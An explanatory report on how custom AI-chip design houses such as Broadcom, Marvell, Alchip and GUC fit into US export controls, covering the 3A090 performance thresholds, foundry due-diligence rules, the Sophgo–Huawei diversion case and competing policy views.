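# Custom AI chip design houses and export controls

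## What chip design houses do and which US export rules apply to them

A chip design house designs all or part of a chip for another firm, and often manages the chip's production too. Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC) do this for AI accelerators, which are chips built to run the arithmetic of AI models fast. Their clients want their own accelerator instead of a standard one from a seller such as Nvidia, but lack a full chip team. The product is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one client or one task.

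The United States has restricted the sale of powerful accelerators to China since October 2022. Design houses complicate those restrictions because a firm that could not design an accelerator alone can hire a design house to do it. This may greatly increase the number of firms that American regulators have to watch, or it may add only a few places to check, since the same few factories still have to make the chips. Which is true depends largely on who does what between the client's first specification and the delivery of finished chips, and on which of those steps US law covers.

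### From specification to delivery

Chip design is slow and expensive. A design can take hundreds of specialised engineers several years, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The cost of designing a chip on the newest manufacturing process rose more than 18-fold between 2006 and 2020, and the report cites a projection of $725 million for a design on the 2-nanometre process. Some firms respond by hiring outside designers, because they cannot maintain a full team or are trying a technology beyond their expertise.

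A cloud company that wants an accelerator for its data centres starts by specifying how fast the chip should multiply, at what numerical precision, with how much memory and on how much power. The company supplies most of these requirements because it knows its own AI models best, and system architects work out with it what a chip can deliver. Peak speed, precision and silicon area also determine whether an accelerator is controlled under US law, so the company's requirements largely determine the chip's legal status before circuit design begins.

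The architects then divide the chip into blocks and decide which to design from scratch and which to license. Licensed blocks are circuits that another firm has already designed and tested, such as processor cores, memory controllers and the high-speed links that carry data on and off the chip. Arm is the best-known licensor. A "soft" block arrives as code describing the circuit, which engineers must still turn into a physical layout, while a "hard" block arrives already laid out. Some interface blocks work with only one manufacturing process, so a client that changes factory may have to license or design them again. Licensors keep their rights in the blocks they license, so a client that owns everything new in its accelerator can still depend on several licensors for the rest.

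In the next stage, logic design, engineers use a hardware description language to specify what each circuit should do, and they simulate the result. A client with some chip engineers can do this itself and pay the design house only for the later stages, rather than for the whole job as a client without engineers does.

In physical layout, engineers position every component of the logic on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, and route the metal wires between the components. They do this with electronic design automation (EDA) software, in a design process of more than 40 steps. They also use a process development kit, a library of components that the foundry supplies for its own manufacturing process. A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by others; the largest here are TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung. Reinsch and Junusova note that even companies that design their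 own chips often work with a design-services team to make sure a design fits the foundry's process.

Once simulation has confirmed function and timing, the designers send the finished design to the foundry as a file of shapes, a step called tape-out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, noted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file.

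Someone then has to buy wafers, the discs of silicon on which a foundry prints many copies of a chip at once. Reinsch and Junusova put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at $30,000, 50% more than a 3-nanometre one. A packager then assembles and tests the dies, usually placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside an accelerator's die. The foundry can do this work, or the customer can take the dies to a separate firm. Regulators care who does the packaging because a packager can combine several dies into one product. BIS has warned of customers who order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion at the foundry, then hire another firm to build it into a package that exceeds the legal limit. Validation engineers test the first finished chips under extreme conditions, and the rest go to the client's data centres.

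Who pays for the wafers and packaging depends on the contract. Under a design-only contract, the design house delivers a design, and the client orders the wafers, arranges the packaging and owns the finished chips. Under a turnkey contract, the design house buys the wafers, has them packaged and sells the finished chips to the client. In both cases, the client pays a one-off engineering fee for the design work, regardless of how many chips are made, and pays for the chips separately.

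Export controls affect turnkey and design-only deals very differently. In a turnkey deal, the design house is the foundry's customer, and the firm that will use the chips need not appear on the wafer order. The design house also sells the chips, so it may have to obtain an export licence. In a design-only deal, the client orders from the foundry in its own name and the design house ships no chips. Controls may still apply to the design house if it sends a design to a client abroad, because BIS also controls the technology and software that go with a controlled chip.

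### Checking the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These powers cover exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. In practice, a design house has to check the buyer against a list and the chip against a performance test. Another rule applies both checks to chips made abroad.

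BIS places foreign parties on the Entity List when the US government considers them a threat to national security or foreign policy, and a supplier needs a licence to send them goods subject to US export controls. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips. In January 2025 it added 16 more, 14 in China and two in Singapore, so a client based outside China can also be on the list.

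In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed entities, but it suspended the rule within weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, an order from an unlisted affiliate does not need a licence merely because its parent is on the List, but the design house still has to find out who the affiliate is buying for.

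US export rules can apply even when neither the design house nor the foundry is American. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad comes under US control if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. In 2022 BIS applied this test to chips above a set performance level that were bound for China. It reasoned that producing advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, and that reaching the controlled performance without them would be extremely hard. An accelerator laid out by a non-American design house for a Chinese client and made by a non-American foundry can therefore need a US licence.

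For certain firms on the Entity List, BIS applied a broader version of the rule, which covers any foreign-made item that meets the direct-product test, with no minimum speed. This version applied to the 13 Chinese entities listed in October 2023. A design house can therefore lose a client suddenly, even if all the chips it makes for that client are slow.

An accelerator made in Taiwan can be subject to US rules wherever it goes, but its seller needs a licence only for certain destinations, buyers and uses. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for the strongest accelerators everywhere. BIS announced that May that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing kept its worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison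 Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The destinations are the country groups BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5, together with Macau and, since 19 November 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For shipments to the five newly added countries, BIS exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the seller reports the shipments. A seller also needs a licence to supply advanced accelerators to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm takes delivery, so on paper a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere.

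### Checking the chip

The performance test is in a control category called 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the test its present form in October 2023, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after learning that some chips not restricted by the 2022 rules could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. The full wording is in BIS's February 2025 correction to its due-diligence rule. Morrison Foerster's list of BIS's November 2026 changes includes none to the thresholds.

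The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The factor of 2 is included because data sheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A reader can therefore usually multiply the speed on the data sheet, in TOPS or teraflops, by the bit length, which is the length of the longer of the two numbers multiplied.

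In BIS's example, a chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion integer operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). A chip that doubles its speed when it halves the length of its numbers has the same TPP at both lengths. If TPP varies with number length, the highest value counts. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip and leaves out any extra speed the maker claims for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip the zeros.

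The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies made on processes with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced chips use. It excludes logic made on older planar processes. It also excludes memory, so a designer cannot lower the chip's performance density by packing more memory around the processor.

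A chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It falls under 3A090.b in two cases:

- TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

Neither part of 3A090 applies to a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and was not designed or marketed for data centres. A cloud company cannot use this exemption for accelerators it orders for its own data centres. Custom chips get no special treatment, since BIS lists ASICs among the chips that 3A090 covers, along with graphics processors and tensor processors.

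Here are the results for five invented accelerators, all meant for data centres.

| Peak speed at 16 bits | TPP | Applicable die area | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 teraflops | 5,120 | 800 mm² | 6.4 | 3A090.a |
| 280 teraflops | 4,480 | 700 mm² | 6.4 | 3A090.a |
| 280 teraflops | 4,480 | 800 mm² | 5.6 | 3A090.b |
| 140 teraflops | 2,240 | 600 mm² | 3.7 | 3A090.b |
| 140 teraflops | 2,240 | 800 mm² | 2.8 | outside both parts |

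The 280-teraflop chip would need more than 2,800 mm² of advanced silicon to fall outside 3A090 altogether. The area needed doubles at a TPP of 2,400, from a little over 750 mm² just below that threshold to more than 1,500 mm² at it. Anyone designing a chip to sell in China without a licence therefore has good reason to keep its TPP below 2,400.

The density test also limits what a designer can gain by splitting a chip up. If a designer splits an accelerator with a TPP of 4,800 on 800 mm² into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 on about 267 mm². That is a density of 6, so 3A090.a still covers each one. If the designer splits it into four, each chip has a TPP of 1,200, which is too low for any part of the test. But the client then has to make four separate chips work as one, and if a packager puts them in a single package, their TPPs add up again.

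BIS controls HBM separately, as 3A090.c, when its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package or stack. 3A090.c does not cover HBM that is already in the same package as a processor if the package's main function is processing. The exporter instead classifies the accelerator as a whole.

The rules also use TPP to measure the combined computing power of many chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. That is equal to 2,500 accelerators at 4,800 each. A design house that sells finished chips to a cloud company outside China may therefore have to ask who rents them.

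When an export requires a licence, BIS decides whether to grant it. For China, it long applied a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 3A090.a threshold, which looks like a substantial loosening.

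Custom chips can rarely qualify for this review. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. An accelerator designed for one Chinese client has no American customers, so its limit is zero. The review also applies only to exports from the United States, so a design house that ships directly from a factory in Taiwan still faces the presumption of denial.

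These rules rely on honest figures from the designer, who knows the chip's peak speed best and could understate it to evade the controls. Since January 2025, foundries and packagers have therefore had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they overcome the presumption in one of the ways BIS accepts.

### Why accelerators have chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain held by so few firms that whoever controls them controls the product. US policy relies heavily on chokepoints. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* identifies chip design and chipmaking equipment as the stages where US leadership gives Washington leverage. Another CSIS analysis says the October 2022 controls aimed, among other things, to cut China off from AI chips and from the US software its engineers could use to design their own.

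An AI accelerator depends first on design software, then on chipmaking equipment, foundries that can run an advanced process, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Reinsch and Junusova, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold 70 to 75 per cent of the world market for design software, and few other firms make software for the entire design process. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foundry in Taiwan is subject to US export rules because of the tools it uses, whoever its customers are.

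Chokepoints can also weaken. The three big EDA firms held about 90 per cent of the Chinese market some six years before Reinsch and Junusova wrote, and their share has fallen as Chinese suppliers have grown. Reinsch and Junusova argue that export controls speed up this decline, because every restriction gives Chinese firms another reason to replace American tools.

Design services fit this picture less well than software or machines do. Design may be an American strength, but design houses sell it by the project to firms that lack it. Hiring a design house solves a client's shortage of engineers, but the client still needs EDA software, a foundry and memory, which the design house has to get from the same suppliers as everyone else.

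## Three views on whether design houses weaken export controls

Officials, analysts and the chip industry disagree about how much design houses weaken export controls. Some officials and analysts fear that design houses let more firms obtain accelerators, some of them without being identified. Officials also point out that very few factories can make these chips, so they can carry out checks there. The American chip industry complains that checks on designers delay chips that don't need controls.

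Most of these arguments are about chip designers in general, and Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and GUC rarely come up. The arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a firm that designs chips for others.

### More firms to watch

The case for worrying about design houses has three premises:

1. Any client with enough money and a specification can get an accelerator, because it can hire the engineers it lacks.
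2. US law restricts an accelerator according to its performance and its user, and the client knows most about both.
3. A firm that stands between the client and the foundry can hide who the client is, how fast the chip is, or both.

If all of this is true, regulators have to watch every firm that designs chips for others, or says it does, as well as Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese firms on the Entity List. They also have to find out who the design firms' clients are.

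Most of the argument about concealment comes from the due-diligence rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. BIS had seen persistent attempts by Chinese firms and others to evade the controls through "intermediaries and/or shell companies", and it pointed to press reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits, so a designer could understate the speed of a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors without triggering the warning.

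BIS refuses to put a firm on its list of approved designers if the firm's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, because such a firm could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false figures. A design house in Taiwan that earns much of its revenue from one Chinese client might face similar pressure, but BIS could not tell this from where the firm is based.

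CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* comes closest to naming design houses as the problem. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas wrote that Chinese firms can exploit "shell companies and intermediary design firms". They describe two ways a company like Huawei could do this before 2025. It could order through a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List, which had to lie to the foundry about the chip's performance. Or it could order through a company outside China, which often had to hide only where the chips would end up, not their performance, because most such companies could buy controlled chips without a licence.

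Huawei got chips through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Sophgo had ordered the dies as its own and passed them to Huawei, and TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for it. These details appear in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), which its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, sent to BIS on 6 August. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says there were millions of dies.

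Moolenaar feared that something similar could happen through designers outside China, because of a gap between two rules. The due-diligence rule presumes that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, but this only determines how US law classifies the chip. Whether the foundry needs a licence also depends on the destination, and it was the AI Diffusion Rule that required one for every country. Once BIS had dropped that rule, a foundry could conclude that it was free to ship unpackaged dies to a designer in Malaysia, for example, without the due-diligence checks. That designer, which BIS might never have approved or even heard of, could then smuggle the dies to China.

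Moolenaar suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) either issue guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. When BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, it kept the presumption. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for unapproved designers, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

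In an article for the newspaper Electronic Times, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean reporter 이 (2026) described the scheme that BIS wanted to block. Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia. The company splits a design into dies that each have too few transistors to attract attention, then orders them from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan.

Front companies are also a problem for any control that lists firms by name. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, made this point about chipmaking equipment in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee. McGuire argued that lists of firms cannot keep pace with China's complex corporate structures, and that countrywide restrictions leave far fewer openings for diversion. McGuire gave the example of GTX Semiconductor, calling it a "cut out" that exists to get round the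 restrictions on its parent. A front company for chip design should be easier to set up than one for toolmaking or chipmaking, since it needs no factory.

Vetting each new designer also takes officials' time. CSIS doubted whether BIS had the capacity to enforce rules this complex. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BIS had extended a compliance deadline for chip designers in allied countries to the end of the year, and that export-control offices were short of staff.

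The Sophgo case is only partly comparable to the work of established design houses such as Broadcom and Alchip. Sophgo passed off a chip meant for Huawei as its own. An established design house does real engineering on its client's chip, so it almost inevitably learns something about the chip's performance, and it has other business to lose. In a turnkey deal, as in the Sophgo case, the firm that orders the wafers from the foundry is not the firm that will end up with the chips. This makes it possible to hide the client, but it is not evidence that any of the four firms has done so.

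Moolenaar's letter is also better evidence that diversion could happen than that it is happening. As far as Moolenaar knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the due-diligence rule since it took effect. He asked BIS whether it had found any diversion by firms that ignored the rule, but cited no case himself.

An advanced chip design is expensive, even if the specification is cheap, so design houses mainly help firms that are already rich, such as large internet companies. Those firms are hard to hide. A state-backed buyer with a front company is a more worrying client, since it could have both the money and a reason to conceal itself.

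### Fewer places to check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a reason for optimism in the same document in which it warned of shell companies, which is that only a small number of foundries can make a chip that falls under 3A090.a. BIS therefore required the foundries to report on their customers and expected them to help verify the "much wider sets" of designers and packagers they work with. For each designer that meets BIS's criteria for temporary trust but has not yet been through its review, the foundry must report every quarter who the designer is and how many controlled chips it bought. The foundry must also fill in a questionnaire about the designer, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. BIS thought this would keep the burden small and place it on the firms best able to spot diversion.

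BIS makes this argument about foundries, but it can be extended to design houses. Many clients without chip teams go to a few established design houses. A design house works closely with each client, often for years, so it can learn more about the client than a foundry could from a wafer order. A scandal over one client would endanger its business with all the others. The design house also depends on a handful of foundries, any of which can cut it off. On this reasoning, regulators can reach many clients by supervising a few design houses.

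Whether design houses concentrate the work of enforcing export controls depends on what their clients would do without them. Some would hire their own engineers and go directly to TSMC, which would have to vet each one as an unfamiliar customer. For these clients, a design house reduces the number of places to check. Others would give up on a custom chip and buy from Nvidia, a large seller that regulators already watch closely. Each design house that takes business from Nvidia gives regulators another seller to watch. Both kinds of client exist, so people can agree on how design houses work and still disagree about their effect.

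BIS has given reputation a formal role. When officials decide whether to approve a designer, they consider its record of complying with export controls, any doubts about its ownership, whether it has long bought advanced chips, and how well it can prevent diversion. Broadcom and Marvell were among the 33 firms on the first list of approved designers in January 2025, but Alchip and GUC were not. BIS still monitors licensing and trade data after approval and can impose reporting duties on an approved firm that causes concern. Losing approval over one doubtful client would complicate Broadcom's foundry orders for all its other clients.

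Foundries have their own reasons to be strict. According to Moolenaar's letter, TSMC faces a potential $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo affair, about twice the value of the wafers, and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. A design house that TSMC drops has almost nowhere else to get an advanced accelerator made.

The Sophgo affair is also the best evidence against relying on a checkpoint. Sophgo ordered from TSMC, at the narrowest point of the supply chain, and TSMC still made the dies. Having few firms to check is of little use if those firms cannot tell a front company from a real customer. Someone who favours supervision through design houses could answer that a design house is better placed than a foundry, because it helps to design the chip and doesn't have to take the client's word for its performance. That is a good answer on performance but a weaker one on who will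 use the chips, since a client can give its design house an accurate specification and still lie about its customers.

Reputation may also restrain design houses less than the argument assumes. Chipmaking equipment is a concentrated business too, with five well-known firms holding 80 to 85 per cent of the market. McGuire cites a congressional report on the customers of the major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. Five Chinese factories now under comprehensive US controls were among the top 30 customers of every one of these toolmakers. The sales were not necessarily illegal, as the toolmakers' own governments often permitted them, but the toolmakers went ahead despite having reputations to lose. If design houses behave the same way, they will refuse the clients they are legally required to refuse and take most of the others, so concentration would make good rules easier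 to enforce but would not make up for bad ones.

The arguments about intermediaries and about concentration are compatible, and BIS uses both. Because there are many chip designers and some of them lie, it asks the few foundries to watch them. The disagreement is over whether design houses are more like the many designers or the few foundries. Broadcom seems closer to the foundries, while a newly registered company in Southeast Asia with one client seems closer to the designers, even if both call themselves design houses.

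### Judging the chip and its user

The chip industry's argument starts with the chips that BIS does not want to stop. The January 2025 presumption covers every logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, and most of these chips are not AI accelerators. A full argument against checking designers would be roughly that the controls exist to keep powerful accelerators away from certain users, and that a chip that is too slow to be of concern, or that goes to a harmless user, poses no such risk, whoever designed it. Broad checks on designers catch these chips as well, take time and drive customers away. On this view, regulators should look at the chip's performance and its user, and leave the rest alone as lawful trade.

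The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the industry's main trade body, has argued for parts of this view. It represents more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of the firms outside the United States. In its March 2025 comments to BIS on the due-diligence rule, the association accepted that export controls are necessary and objected mainly to how many chips the rule covered.

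The association first asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it thought were unlikely to train AI models. The rule mainly concerns chips that have more than 30 billion transistors and are packaged with HBM. But a packager could pass 30 billion by combining four dies of just under 10 billion transistors each. To address this, the association suggested that BIS could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a direct connection between dies.

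The association also asked BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, a request particularly relevant to design houses. These wafers carry several customers' designs so that the customers can share the cost, and chip firms often use them to make a few prototypes before full production. Each design usually yields only a few hundred dies per batch. If BIS would not exempt the wafers, the association asked it to at least accept the foundry's own word that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Failing that, the association proposed a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers for each end user in each production run.

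A rough calculation partly supports the request. If a client got 600 dies and every one was a full accelerator with a TPP of 4,800, their combined TPP would be 2.88 million. That is less than a quarter of the 12 million above which BIS now restricts a data centre's services to Chinese companies. But the limit would apply to each run separately, so the exemption would also need a yearly limit to stop a client from getting more dies through repeated runs.

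The association also complained that parts of the rule were hard to follow in practice. If BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, the foundry may need a statement from an approved packager about the final transistor count before it ships the wafers. The packager has not received the wafers yet, so it can only describe the planned package. The rule also doesn't specify whether to count dummy transistors, which do no computing and only keep the chip's surface even during manufacture.

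CSIS supports the general complaint. Lin and Harithas found that the rule affects more chips than the industry expected, and that even a chip well below the performance limits can be blocked from export if the foundry cannot get a statement about it from anyone BIS trusts. Chinese designers could not become approved or authorised themselves, so Lin and Harithas advised them to use approved packagers outside China that could vouch for their chips.

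The November 2026 rule closed that route. According to 이, a foundry or an approved packager can no longer vouch for a chip if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or another country of concern, or in one of the five countries that BIS added in November. The designer must itself be approved or authorised. Smaller designers without that status had been the main users of the old routes, and 이 reports concern in Korea, which has six of the 24 approved packagers. A small designer in Singapore with a harmless networking chip now faces much the same obstacle as a front company with an accelerator. BIS might reply that it cannot tell the two apart in advance, but the industry complains that honest firms bear the burden.

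The association's most general claim is that controls drive customers away. About 70 per cent of the industry's revenue comes from overseas, and the association argued that recent controls were already pushing many customers to suppliers outside the United States. It did not quantify this shift, and it asked the Commerce Department to study how far foreign firms were designing American technology out of their products. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that later, in April, the association called the AI Diffusion Rule flawed and thought the chip controls were complicated and far-reaching enough to harm the US industry's long-term competitiveness. In October, in comments on the rule about affiliates of listed companies, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) advised BIS to avoid unilateral controls.

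There is good evidence that unilateral controls can shift business in this way, though it comes from the chipmaking tool industry. McGuire reports that between 2022 and 2024, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 per cent. McGuire concludes that Washington should bring its allies' firms under the same restrictions, whereas the association would prefer fewer unilateral restrictions.

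ASML and Tokyo Electron could take this business because US rules did not stop them. But if a Chinese client leaves Broadcom for a design house in Taiwan and stays with TSMC as its foundry, the foreign direct product rule still applies to its accelerator. The client escapes US controls only if it also changes foundry, probably to a Chinese one. Checks on designers could even send work to the big American design houses, because a client outside China may prefer an approved firm like Broadcom to a small competitor that BIS has not vetted.

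The association asked BIS to extend approved status to subsidiaries along with their parent companies, a request that makes sense only if it matters who designed the chip. It never argued that the designer's identity should be irrelevant.

The performance limits rely on the designer's figures. BIS prefers facts that other firms can verify, so it uses the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the packager can confirm. But transistor count is only a rough guide to speed, so BIS still has to decide whose figures to believe. The association and BIS therefore disagree about how small a chip should be before BIS no longer considers who designed it.

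### What the disagreement turns on

People who disagree about whether design houses weaken export controls are often counting different firms. Some count the firms that can take a modern accelerator from a specification to a working chip, and because there are very few, they think regulators have a manageable job. Others count the companies that could put their name on a wafer order, and that number has no upper limit because registering a new company is cheap. The first count is relevant to supervising honest design houses, while the second is relevant to catching dishonest ones.

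The answer also depends on who legally counts as the chip's designer. When a client writes the specification and a design house does the layout, either could claim to be the designer. If the design house is the legal designer, an unknown client can benefit from Broadcom's approval without being reviewed itself, which makes hidden clients a more serious concern. If the client is the legal designer, hiring a well-known design house gives it no legal advantage. BIS can then examine the client directly, but it has many more firms to examine.

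A few firms could act as checkpoints only if they know how fast a chip is and who will use it. A design house that knows the speed but has to guess the user can enforce the performance limits but do little about front companies. If the foundries know neither, having so few of them helps enforcement less than it seems.

Design houses' record with Chinese clients tests the argument from reputation. Alchip worked for the Chinese chip designer Phytium until the United States put Phytium on the Entity List, and Broadcom has reportedly worked with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on an accelerator below the performance limits. If design houses drop clients only when the law forces them to, concern for their reputation adds little restraint beyond the law. People who think a chip's performance should decide what is allowed will see the ByteDance work as ordinary lawful trade, while those who worry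 about access to design skill will see a Chinese company getting expert help with a chip it might have struggled to design alone.

If a foreign design house turns away a Chinese client, the client may have to give up its accelerator, or it may take the work to a Chinese design house and foundry. Switching to Chinese firms costs foreign firms revenue and gives Chinese engineers practice, but it could still serve the aim of the controls if the client ends up with a much slower chip. In November 2025, McGuire estimated that the best Chinese AI chips had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American ones, and expected the gap to widen.

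## How many firms design AI accelerators, and how many they depend on

By late 2026, company statements and press reports had linked six companies outside China to custom accelerators from a design house: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. Five design houses worked on these chips. They depend on a barely larger group of suppliers for wafers, packaging and memory, and some of those suppliers provide more than one of the three.

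### Firms at each stage

The table leaves out Nvidia, AMD and other companies that design accelerators for general sale, as well as Chinese clients and Chinese design houses.

| Stage | Number | Firms | What puts a firm on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 6 to 8 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, and up to two that Broadcom has not named | A company statement or press report connects it with an accelerator from a design house |
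| Design houses | 5 | Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip, GUC | It works on an accelerator for one of these clients |
| Foundries | 3 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | It offers a process of about 3 nanometres or finer |
| Advanced packagers | 5 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE, Amkor | It can put large logic dies and HBM in one package |
| HBM makers | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | It sells HBM in volume |

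The client count is the least certain. Anthropic is on the list because it gets accelerators through Broadcom, but those chips are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), so only five of the six named clients have their own accelerator. The count is a range because Broadcom's two unnamed customers could be Amazon and Microsoft. Design houses also work for start-ups and other small clients that get little press attention, so a complete list would be longer.

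MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, recently joined the design houses. Other firms, such as Socionext of Japan, design advanced chips to order, but the big cloud companies' main projects are with the five in the table.

The number of foundries depends on how advanced a process has to be. A chip made on an older process can still exceed the 3A090 limits, and BIS's presumption about advanced logic chips starts at 16/14 nanometres. At that level GlobalFoundries and UMC also qualify, which makes five foundries outside China. If only actual orders count, the number may fall to one, because TSMC makes both Google's TPUs and OpenAI's new chip.

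The last three rows have 11 entries but only seven companies, because Samsung appears in all three and TSMC and Intel each appear in two. TSMC is also GUC's largest shareholder, so design houses and foundries are not always independent of each other. BIS has approved 24 packagers, but far fewer can assemble a large accelerator with HBM in volume.

### Who designs for whom

| Client | Design house | Accelerator | Status |
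|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom | TPU | Confirmed |
| Google | MediaTek | TPU v8i | Reported |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | Google's TPU | Confirmed |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | Jalapeño | Confirmed |
| Meta | Broadcom | MTIA | Confirmed |
| Two unnamed customers | Broadcom | Not public | Confirmed, without names |
| Amazon | Marvell | Trainium | Partnership confirmed, chip reported |
| Amazon | Alchip | Trainium | Reported |
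| Microsoft | Marvell | Maia | Reported |
| Microsoft | GUC | Maia | Reported |

Broadcom's pairings are the best documented, because its chief executive, Hock Tan, discusses them on investor calls. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan spoke in June of "six core customers" and named four. He gave the size of most orders in gigawatts of electrical power that the finished data centres will draw. Anthropic was to get access to more than one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and another five from 2027. OpenAI had committed to 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, part of a planned 10 by 2029, and Meta had committed to three by the end of 2028. The two unnamed customers had placed orders worth $6 billion, with shipments to start late in 2026.

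OpenAI's chip shows how quickly a company can acquire an accelerator with outside help. In March 2025, there were only reports that OpenAI had turned to Broadcom for its first custom chip (Meyer, 2025, *Broadcom shares pop as the U.S. chipmaker brings good news*). OpenAI unveiled the chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI developed it jointly with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts Broadcom-designed, TSMC-built inference chip as model makers diversify silicon*). Broadcom was shipping it by September. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) quotes Tan as saying that Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell at inference (running a trained model).

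Tan has an interest in praising the chip, and his comparison covers only OpenAI's own kind of work. Still, a company that had never released an accelerator now has one that its supplier compares with Nvidia's best. This is good evidence for the worry that money and a specification are enough to get such a chip. But few companies can order on OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI helped develop the chip rather than just supplying a specification.

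The pairings marked "reported" in the table deserve some caution, because reports about unnamed clients can be wrong. In September 2025 Broadcom announced a fourth accelerator customer with an order worth more than $10 billion, and LongPort passed on a report that the customer was OpenAI. In December Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, said it was Anthropic.

Most of those are with the smaller design houses. In December 2024, Marvell announced a five-year agreement with Amazon's cloud division covering custom AI products and other chips. Press reports link Marvell and Alchip to Amazon's Trainium accelerators, and Marvell and GUC to Microsoft's Maia. Design houses usually promise their clients confidentiality, so the clients decide how much becomes public.

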